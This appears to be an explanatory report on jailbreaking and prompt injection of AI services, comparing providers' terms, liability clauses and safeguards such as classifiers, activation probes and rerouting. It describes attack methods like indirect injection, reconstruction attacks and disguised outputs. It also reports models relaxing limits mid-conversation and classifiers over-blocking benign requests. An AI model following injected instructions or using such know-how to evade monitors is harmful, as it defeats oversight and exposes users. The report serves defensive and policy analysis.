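# Can user-conduct rules govern jailbreaking and prompt injection of AI services?

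## What are jailbreaking and prompt injection, and who does them?

Jailbreaking means prompting an AI language model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, such as helping with a weapon or a fraud. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. It is called indirect when an outsider places the text in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

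A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that makes a model available and runs its safeguards. An operator is a business that builds a product on a provider's model, such as an online shop whose help desk runs on Claude or GPT. Safeguards include any measure that prevents, blocks or detects misuse, from training the model to closing accounts. A common safeguard is the classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. A user-conduct rule is a rule in the provider's terms or usage policy on what users may not do, backed by penalties such as suspension. How much these rules can achieve depends on why the attacks work and who carries them out.

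### One stream of text

A chatbot user sees a text box and the conversation so far, but the model receives more text than that. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions that the provider or operator writes in ordinary language. The conversation follows, along with anything the software has fetched to help with the answer. AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), gives the example of a financial assistant that the developer has told to be helpful and concise. When a user asks about a company's cash flow, the software looks up financial documents and adds them to the instructions and the question. The model then processes all of it as one run of text.

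Older software had a similar weakness. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a partly written command. In an attack known as SQL injection, visitors could run their own commands by typing fragments of SQL, the database language. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes the fix, called prepared statements, in which the developer writes the command in advance with placeholders for the data, so nothing a visitor types can alter the command.

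NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model in separate channels. A database can tell a command from a value, but a model receives the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents and the output of other software as one stream of tokens (the small units into which it breaks text). Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, makes this point in its guide to the risk list of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP concedes that prompt injection has no clean equivalent of the prepared statement, which keeps commands and values separate in database queries.

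Developers tag the parts of the stream as system, user or model. A model is trained to follow these tags, but nothing forces it to. Simon Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes a study in which Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined how models identify who is speaking. They found that the style of a passage influenced models more than its tag. When they reworded attack texts so that the style no longer resembled that of a trusted role but the meaning stayed the same to a human reader, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. These figures come from one dataset and one family of attacks, but such a large drop from a change of style suggests that models don't treat the tags as binding.

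### Three sets of definitions

Willison recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. His March 2024 definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by what is attacked. Prompt injection targets an application by joining untrusted input to a prompt that the application's developer wrote and trusts, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model itself. Willison holds that there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. Someone who talks a model into giving a forbidden recipe, with no developer's prompt involved, is therefore only jailbreaking it. A customer who gets a shop's assistant to ignore the shop's instructions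 and promise a refund is using prompt injection, and not necessarily bypassing any safety filter.

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's position. In a "direct prompting attack", the attacker is the primary user, who sends queries to the model. Direct prompt injection is the subset in which that user's instructions are combined with higher-trust instructions, such as the system prompt. A jailbreak, in NIST's terms, is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around limits on what the model may produce, for instance by overcoming its refusals. One message may be both if it overrides an operator's instructions and defeats a refusal. Indirect prompt injection requires what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change a document or page that the model will later read. By NIST's glossary, every jailbreak comes from the primary user, but the chapter on indirect injection also describes outsiders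 using jailbreaks.

OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first in the current edition of its list, published on August 3. It defines prompt injection by its effect, as any text, image or sound input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. As Respan summarises the entry, injection is direct when it comes from a user or someone with the user's access, and indirect when it arrives in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. Jailbreaking is a kind of direct injection that targets the model's safety protocols, so OWASP counts it as prompt injection, whereas Willison treats the two as separate.

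Prompt injection's first place on OWASP's list is weak evidence of how often it happens. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the same gap between rank and recorded incidents would appear if practitioners feared injection more than it has so far hurt them.

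Other sources use the terms more loosely than these documents do. Google's help page on enforcing its generative AI prohibited use policy lists "attempts to circumvent safety protections (e.g. prompt injections)" among the signs of misuse. Most security writers would call such attempts jailbreaking. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how each technique can help set up the other but treats them as distinct. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term when they meant the other. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff (2024) wrote that he had long understood jailbreaking as tricking a model into things that break a company's terms of service, but changed his mind after an exchange on X. Under his old definition, each company's terms would determine what counts as a jailbreak, so the same prompt could be a jailbreak at one company but not at another.

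The definition of prompt injection is still unsettled. On August 30, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's objection that an attack on a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) was not classic prompt injection. The model had not followed a planted instruction but had been misled by its environment.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, each a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Some narrow jailbreaks are minor because they only get past a classifier to an answer that was probably harmless and that the provider had blocked as a precaution. A rule that only prohibits bypassing safeguards does not distinguish these minor jailbreaks from serious ones.

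### Who acts, and who has agreed to what

For a conduct rule, who wrote the text and what that person has agreed to matter more than the name of the technique. Most instances fall into one of four cases.

| Case | Who acts | Who is harmed | Has the actor accepted the provider's terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot for their own purposes | The account holder | Anyone the user turns the output against, sometimes the user, often nobody | Yes, on opening the account |
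| A user injects instructions into an operator's product | The operator's customer | The operator, and other customers if the product can reach their data | Often only the operator's terms; the operator has accepted the provider's |
| An outsider hides instructions in a web page or file | A stranger to the conversation | Usually the user for whom the model is working | No, or only through an account that plays no part in the attack |
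| A business sells access with the safeguards bypassed | The seller, and then its customers | The provider, and the people its customers target | The seller, if it opened the accounts itself; its customers often have not |

Most usage policies seem to be written for the account holder in the first row. In the second row, a business stands between the user and the provider. A shopper who manipulates a store's assistant may not know which company's model it uses, and the provider may know the shopper only as part of the store's traffic.

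In the third row, the attacker is an outsider rather than the user, and NIST observes that in many cases the primary user is harmed. The outsider may make the model useless to its user, make it give false summaries or recommend fraudulent products, or get it to leak private data. If the model is an agent that can send emails or run code, the outsider may also use it to act with the user's permissions. All of this appears in the provider's records under the account of a user who did nothing wrong.

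The table leaves out some people who defeat safeguards. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. They don't need an account to do this, so there is none to suspend. NIST treats this retraining as a separate class of attack because it changes the model and doesn't require a clever prompt.

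### Why intent matters

NIST defines a jailbreak as deliberate, but OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes accidents. In an example from OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), a company screening candidates puts an instruction into a job advertisement to catch applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction asks a model to improve a résumé, which triggers the prompt injection even though the applicant isn't attacking anybody.

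The intent behind deliberate requests is harder to judge. A question about the lethal dose of a common medicine may come from a poisoner, a novelist, a tester checking whether the model refuses, or someone thinking of suicide. If the model declines and the person rephrases until it answers, all four have bypassed the safeguard in the same way. Testers' requests are especially likely to look like abuse. NIST lists several public collections of test prompts, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, for measuring how easily models can be jailbroken. Someone who runs such a collection against a live service deliberately sends it a long series of requests that it should refuse.

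Computer security has the same difficulty, since defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Anthropic therefore treats a request to look for vulnerabilities as ambiguous. When it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block ambiguous requests and many that were probably benign, accepting that this would frustrate some users. People then disputed whether anyone had really jailbroken the model, partly because they disagreed about whether a request to repair faulty code can count as a bypass.

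A classifier can block a request without determining what the user meant, though a novelist with an innocent purpose may then lose an answer. A penalty is a judgement about the person. It implies wrongdoing and takes away an account, perhaps one that a livelihood depends on. NIST's advice on monitoring is for providers and operators to ban or otherwise act against users "if their intentions appear malicious". The provider has to judge those intentions from text, an account history and perhaps a payment record.

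### What it would take for a rule to govern

Providers would need conduct rules less if safeguards were reliable, but people in the field don't expect that soon. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume someone will eventually get past the boundary around a model's instructions. Conduct rules are meant to restrain the person when the technology fails to stop the prompt. For these rules to actually govern jailbreaking and prompt injection, they must bind the person who acts, someone must notice the breach, and the penalty must change what people do.

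One of these conditions is that the rules bind the person, and a contract binds those who have entered into it. It clearly covers an account holder who jailbreaks a chatbot. It covers an operator's customer only if the operator passes on the provider's rules, and it hardly applies to a stranger who plants text in a web page.

Two measures describe how well a provider detects attempts. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real attempts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or sessions that it flags. A provider can usually raise the detection rate by accepting a higher false positive rate, but then more novelists and testers come under suspicion. Providers also can't see some of the preparation. NIST notes that certain attacks developed on openly released models also work on closed commercial ones, so an attacker can develop an attack privately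 and use only the finished version on the provider's service.

NIST suggests that identity checks and a clear policy of restricting access after violations may make monitoring more effective. Identity checks probably help because suspension is a serious threat to a programmer whose work depends on one account but does little to deter someone who can quickly open another. Even a ban that holds may only move the person to a rival service or a model running on their own machine, which protects the provider's product but leaves the total amount of jailbreaking about the same.

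## What do providers' rules forbid, and what do they make users answer for?

A provider usually spreads its rules over several documents. The terms of service form the contract with an individual user, a usage policy lists forbidden uses, and a separate agreement covers business customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have at least two such documents that forbid getting around safeguards, but their wording differs on whether a failed attempt is a violation and on who may test the safeguards.

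### Attempts, results and permission to test

Google's ban is the broadest. In the US terms that took effect on July 30, Google (2026) forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection", except within its own safety and bug testing programs. The clause applies whether or not the attempt succeeds and whatever the model produces, so someone who tries to jailbreak Google's chatbot Gemini and gets only refusals has probably broken it. Google (2024) had already used the same wording in its European terms of May 22, 2024.

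Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to generate or distribute content that facilitates "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters". On a literal reading, a failed jailbreak doesn't breach this rule, because it has generated no such content. But Google gives manipulating the model as an example, and its help page on enforcement counts attempts as misuse. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm, but a scientist can't tell beforehand whether it will. An archived version of Google Cloud's acceptable use policy also forbids business customers to test the services for vulnerabilities or evade their filters, unless the customer's agreement expressly allows it.

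Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids "intentionally" bypassing or interfering with the guardrails in its products, and gives the example of "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)". Giving the instruction seems to be enough, whether or not the model obeys. The ban does not apply to a person who sets off a prompt injection by accident, like the job applicant in OWASP's example, or to a tester who has Anthropic's prior authorisation. The current version took effect on November 12, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies.

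Anthropic adds that running into a block is not by itself a violation. The blocked request may still be one, because the policy forbids some requests outright, such as asking for methods of suicide. Anthropic doesn't specify how much rephrasing counts as bypassing a guardrail. Its contract with individuals, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), also bans "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", with no condition about intent or permission.

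OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" that the company has put on its services. This main clause does not mention jailbreaking by name, and it has no exception for testing. The same list forbids people to "attempt" to reverse engineer OpenAI's models, meaning to work out how they are built, but the clause on safeguards does not include the word "attempt". A suspended user could therefore argue that only a successful bypass is a breach. The argument might not get the account back, because OpenAI may also suspend anyone whose use could cause risk or harm. OpenAI's agreement with business customers words the safeguards clause in almost the same way.

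### The same ban at other providers

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the consumer terms of six services in the European Union: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, China's DeepSeek and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. They analyzed 21 documents as they stood on November 6, 2025, using a codebook of 59 questions, such as what users may not enter and who is liable for the output. Two people annotated each service. Annotators differed in 86 places, mostly because only one had recorded something, and they resolved the differences with a colleague experienced in reading legal terms.

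They report that every provider except Google explicitly prohibits jailbreaking and reverse engineering. The exception looks like a mistake, because the Google terms they list, dated May 22, 2024, forbid both by name. It also conflicts with their appendix table, which marks Gemini as prohibiting reverse engineering. The mistake may come from the codebook, which has a question about reverse engineering but none about jailbreaking. Google's help page, which treats prompt injection as misuse, is therefore consistent with its contract. With that correction, all six services ban jailbreaking, including Le Chat.

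In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. They collected the terms of xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI in November 2025 and sorted the clauses into 15 categories. Only four categories appeared in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform. Rules on platform abuse often cover breaching guardrails and getting around bans. But the category is too broad to show whether xAI forbids merely attempting either. Neither study covers Meta, so the pattern may not extend to every large provider.

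Davidson and colleagues are also concerned that the terms, as they read them, prohibit independent research on how easily users can breach guardrails, despite its importance to the public. Google and Anthropic allow this research, but only with their permission, so each company chooses who examines it. A later section covers what protection researchers have when they report a jailbreak.

### Who is responsible for the output

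Pandit and colleagues found that under all six sets of terms, users are responsible and liable for both their inputs and the resulting outputs, and the provider accepts liability for neither. All six companies reserve the right to suspend or terminate an account over a violation, but none specifies which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. None gives users guidance on how their inputs lead to the outputs they are liable for.

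The contracts make users answer for outputs in different ways. OpenAI defines input and output together as "Content" and makes the user responsible for Content. Anthropic makes users responsible for their inputs and for "Actions", its term for things the model does on their behalf, such as operating software. Users could easily miss their responsibility for outputs, which appears further down in the part on indemnities, where they promise to cover losses arising from their use of the service and its outputs.

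These clauses predate the 2026 studies. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier work by Lilian Edwards and others, who examined 13 providers' terms and found that they placed the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content on the user unconditionally. Edwards and her co-authors thought that AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, as internet platforms do with material their users upload. A weakness of this comparison is that an AI provider's own model writes the answer, whereas a video site hosts films that other people made.

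Providers have since extended users' responsibility to agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions of its agentic features and the content they share on a user's behalf. Anthropic also makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, including when an agent acts through a browser or another connected system. Neither company makes an exception in these clauses for agents misled by a stranger's hidden instructions. A user could therefore be responsible under the contract for an act that an attacker designed and the user did not request.

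Treude (2026) argues in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* that such terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent. This makes sense for a tool that suggests a line of code for a programmer to accept or reject, but less sense for an agent that makes a long series of changes that nobody reviews one by one.

### Caps and indemnities

A liability cap limits how much the provider will owe the user. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims, such as when someone else sues the provider over something a user did. The table compares the US terms for individual accounts.

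| Provider | Most that the provider will owe the user | Who must indemnify the provider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' payments for the service, whichever is greater | Businesses and organisations |
| Google | $200 or 12 months' fees for the service, whichever is greater | Businesses and organisations |
| Anthropic | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater | Every user |

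All three companies apply their caps only as far as the law allows, and Google adds that it does not limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The largest difference, shown in the last column, is that individuals who use Claude promise to cover Anthropic's losses, including reasonable legal fees, from their use of the service and from any breach or alleged breach of the terms. Individuals who use ChatGPT or Gemini make no such promise. A separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* applies to consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so Claude users there may not have made this promise either.

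Programmers often owe indemnities as well. Treude compared 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood on February 12, 2026. Two researchers independently coded each clause for ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegated use. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform. Cursor's indemnity covers claims arising from unauthorised use, violations of law and the content that users submit. JetBrains's indemnity extends to claims about outputs, including outputs that a user has combined with other data. The Anthropic document that caps the company's exposure also contains an indemnity about as broad as Replit's, so Treude contrasts Anthropic too sharply with these companies when he describes it as limiting its exposure through a cap.

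Providers occasionally indemnify their customers. OpenAI does so for businesses that use its programming interface or ChatGPT Enterprise, covering claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. The protection lapses if the customer or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features. For example, a visitor to a shop's image generator, built on OpenAI's models, might get past the filters and produce a copy of a photographer's work. If the photographer sued the shop, OpenAI could argue that the visitor ignored a safety restriction and that the shop must pay for its own defence. An operator therefore has a financial reason to stop its customers from jailbreaking, though the indemnity covers only intellectual property claims.

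### A forbidden answer, from breach to lawsuit

Suppose a man in Ohio asks a chatbot to write emails in the name of a local bank. The chatbot refuses but complies after he tries a jailbreak. He sends the emails. One of the bank's customers loses $20,000 and sues both him and the provider.

Whichever of the three companies runs the chatbot, he has broken at least two of its rules, one against getting around safeguards and one against fraud or illegal activity. Once he has sent the emails, the fraud alone would justify closing his account, so the provider hardly needs the rule on jailbreaking. That rule is more useful if the provider notices him before he has sent anything, because it lets the provider act on the attempt without waiting for a victim or proving what he meant to do with the text.

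The companies act at different thresholds. Anthropic may warn a user, slow down or limit the service, or suspend or close the account if it merely suspects a violation. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access if it "determines" that a user has breached its terms. Google requires a material or repeated breach, or conduct that causes harm or liability. Its help page lists only repeated violations of its generative AI policy as grounds for restrictions. Under these terms, a user might therefore lose a Claude account, but not a Google account, over a single failed jailbreak. Google promises advance notice and a chance to respond when reasonably possible, unless notice would cause harm or compromise an investigation. All three companies let users appeal.

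The bank's customer has not agreed to the provider's contract with the man, so it does not stop her from suing the provider, and the cap limits only what the provider owes him, not what it may owe her. If a court orders the provider to pay part of her loss, the provider may try to recover the money from him. Anthropic could demand it under his indemnity, along with its legal costs. OpenAI and Google could not rely on an indemnity, because he is an individual, and would probably have to sue him for breach of contract. If he had been acting for a company, that company would owe an indemnity under all three sets of terms.

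Any of them might fail to recover the money, since a man who defrauds strangers may not have $20,000. Indemnities are more useful against businesses, which have assets and often insurance. Their main effect on individuals may be to discourage them from suing or from defending a claim. A later section covers how far courts enforce such clauses.

### Can users answer for a system they don't control?

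Providers have good reasons to write such rules, which give notice of what is forbidden, provide a ground for removing people who abuse the service, and settle in advance who bears which risk. Pandit and colleagues object that users become liable for a system they can neither inspect nor control. The strength of this objection depends on which of these purposes the rule serves.

The terms give users poor notice of the rules. Earlier research cited by Pandit and colleagues found that people don't read such documents. In their own study, five of the six providers spread the terms over several pages, and the link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page on every device they tried. But a person who sets out to jailbreak a chatbot hardly needs the terms, because they already know from the refusal that the provider doesn't want to give that answer. The people who lack notice are those whose conduct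 is borderline, such as a novelist who rewords a question about poison and has no way to know when rewording becomes a bypass.

Users choose whether to try to defeat a model's safeguards, so their lack of control over what it produces is a weak objection to using the rules to close accounts for deliberate jailbreaking. Users do have a fair complaint about procedure, since none of the six providers explains how it weighs the severity of a violation.

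The criticism is much stronger when applied to how the terms allocate risk. An output depends on the model, the system prompt and the user's input, but the user supplies only the input. The provider also runs filters whose workings it doesn't disclose. A careful user who wanted to learn what triggers a harmful answer would have to probe the filters or examine the model, and the terms forbid both. Pandit and colleagues conclude that users cannot fulfil some of their responsibilities without violating the terms. They think the clauses may be unfair under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which covers terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. They report no court ruling on that conclusion, so it remains an argument for regulators to investigate.

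Davidson and colleagues cite reporting that people used Grok to make at least 20,000 sexualised images in the weeks after December 25, 2025, including images of children and of women who had not consented. According to Pandit and colleagues, the social network X, where people used Grok, insisted that only users were responsible for the outputs. The users who asked for the images were to blame, but xAI decided what Grok would produce, and a change to the product could have stopped far more images than suspending users one at a time. A contract that places all the responsibility on users gives the company less reason to make that change.

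Someone who has deliberately defeated a safeguard is in a weaker position to blame the provider for the answer than an ordinary user. Yet the clauses on responsibility apply equally to a person who asks an innocent question and receives a defamatory answer, and to one whose agent has obeyed a stranger's hidden instructions. Of the terms compared here, OpenAI's indemnity for businesses comes closest to drawing this distinction, because it protects customers by default and withdraws the protection if they or their users ignored the safety features. Similar terms for consumers would make the provider answerable for ordinary use and the user answerable for a deliberate bypass, though the provider would need evidence of the bypass.

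## How do providers detect and block attempts?

Most of a provider's evidence that someone has bypassed a safeguard comes from the systems it uses to block harmful answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it and later detection of abuse, and Anthropic combines similar measures. Suppose a chatbot user disguises a request for working code to exploit a flaw in a company's web server with a jailbreak. The user may be a criminal, or a tester the company hired to check its defences. The request may meet up to six layers of safeguards, though not every provider applies all of them to every request.

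### Training the model to refuse

The innermost safeguard is the model itself. It receives the whole stream of text and generates its answer one token at a time. Training has made a refusal the most likely answer to certain requests, but the model does not separately judge whether to allow a request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, so that its refusals hold up better against jailbreaks. OpenAI uses the same method to teach the model to rank instructions by source. A user's message should not override the system's or developer's instructions, and commands in outside content should not divert an agent from the user's request. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so two people may get different answers to the same question.

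Refusal training tends to miss requests that are framed respectably or built up over a long conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted users. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. It was also slightly more likely than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the user framed this as an academic or historical exercise.

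### Training a classifier

An input classifier may stop a request even if the model would comply with it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one by retraining a language model for this single task. The classifier receives the user's entire input and scores how likely it is to be harmful.

Training the classifier starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The example for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then generates requests and answers in every category, and another model filters out any refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms. They also use a model to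 generate new attacks, and add large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

This extra layer made a large difference in Anthropic's tests. On a sample of prompts from people the company had invited to attack the system, refusal training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%. These figures are weak evidence of how well refusals work today, because the attackers wrote the prompts to get past classifiers and the model they attacked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024.

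Input classifiers tend to miss what *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) calls reconstruction attacks. These scatter a harmful request through a longer text in harmless-looking pieces, and the request becomes recognisable only when the model reassembles it.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier produces a number, and the provider has to decide which numbers lead to a block. It does this by setting a threshold and blocking everything that scores above it. Two rates describe the result:

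Detection rate = attempts flagged ÷ all attempts

False positive rate = harmless requests flagged ÷ all harmless requests

Suppose a service receives 100 attempts and 10,000 harmless requests. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier might flag 95 of the attempts and 500 of the harmless requests, a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. If the provider raises the threshold to 0.9, the classifier might flag 70 attempts and 20 harmless requests, so the rates fall to 70% and 0.2%. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed attempt or a wrongful block can do.

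Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of classifier thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. For single questions from WildChat, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.

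These limits matter because a classifier can easily block attacks by blocking almost everything. Anthropic's early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

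### Probes inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers as its input instead of the text. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

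Training a probe is harder than the formula suggests because each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange can begin with the same words as an innocent one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give uncertain scores to that shared opening, even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. Training then penalizes a low score on a harmless opening only slightly, but penalizes a confident false alarm heavily. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

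In Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic ran it on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the full system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The probe's threshold can be low because users normally don't notice when an exchange is escalated.

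OpenAI uses probes similarly for its higher-risk uses and calls them activation classifiers. If the activations suggest that Astra is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how researchers turned probes from a tool for studying models into safety monitors, which often detect problems earlier and with less computation than classifiers that process text.

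A probe works only for the model and policy its developers trained it for. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that its probe applies one fixed cybersecurity policy and needs access to the model's activations. An operator that reaches a model only through the provider's interface therefore can't add such a probe itself. Another language model labeled the training data in that study, so the probe may have learned that model's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

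### Checking the answer

As the model writes each token, an output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. While people invited by Sharma and colleagues were attacking the system, a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so one participant's report first looked like a universal jailbreak.

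A classifier that sees only the answer can miss a harmful one that the model has disguised, because its meaning may be clear only to someone who knows the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the question and answer together. In their tests, attackers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. Disguising answers can also make them less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

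The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair. Adding the probe and making other improvements reduced computation to 3.5% of the older pair's. Cunningham and colleagues also present the 0.05% refusal rate as a large improvement on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. That comparison overstates the improvement, because when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and an intermediate version without probes refused 0.036%. The main gains were therefore lower computation and greater resistance to attack.

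OpenAI checks answers in two steps. A fast classifier determines whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a "safety reasoner" decides which category of threat the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. The safety reasoner is a language model trained to apply a written policy. Such a model is easier to adapt to a new policy than a classifier, but OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

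### A weaker model and a wider safety margin

A provider can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation. When the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5 flag a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement in which high-risk traffic went to GPT-5.2. Rerouting relies entirely on the classifiers to identify risky requests. It protects people only to the extent that the second model is less dangerous, so it does little against an attacker who can get everything they need from the weaker model.

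False positives disrupt users less when blocked requests go to a weaker model, since users usually still get an answer. This helps explain why Anthropic could give Fable 5 a large "safety margin", with classifiers that blocked even probably harmless requests unless they looked very clearly safe. Anthropic says the margin catches some harmful requests that the classifiers would otherwise miss, and stops minor jailbreaks that only get a request as far as the margin.

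SecurityWeek reported that at launch in June, at least 95% of sessions ran without any switch to the weaker model. The share varied widely between users because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company later rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. But when Anthropic trained a new classifier in June to stop one reported bypass, it acknowledged that routine coding and debugging would trigger more false alarms.

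For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), developing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
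| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, though the margin causes some false positives |

With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic now lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers more often lack the source code and have to search the compiled version.

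### The same request from a tester and a criminal

The request for code to exploit the company's web server is high-risk dual use. Anthropic admits that these activities are part of a security professional's daily work and that context separates legitimate use from harmful use: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The hired tester and the criminal could send exactly the same words. A classifier would then give both the same score, so no threshold could separate them. Better training data would not solve this, because the tester's contract with the company isn't in the text.

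This also makes the two error rates harder to interpret. Blocking the request is a correct detection if the criminal sent it and a false positive if the tester did. Anyone calculating the rates from text alone must first decide how to count such requests. Anthropic counts all high-risk dual use as harmful, so it can report a high detection rate while blocking many legitimate professionals.

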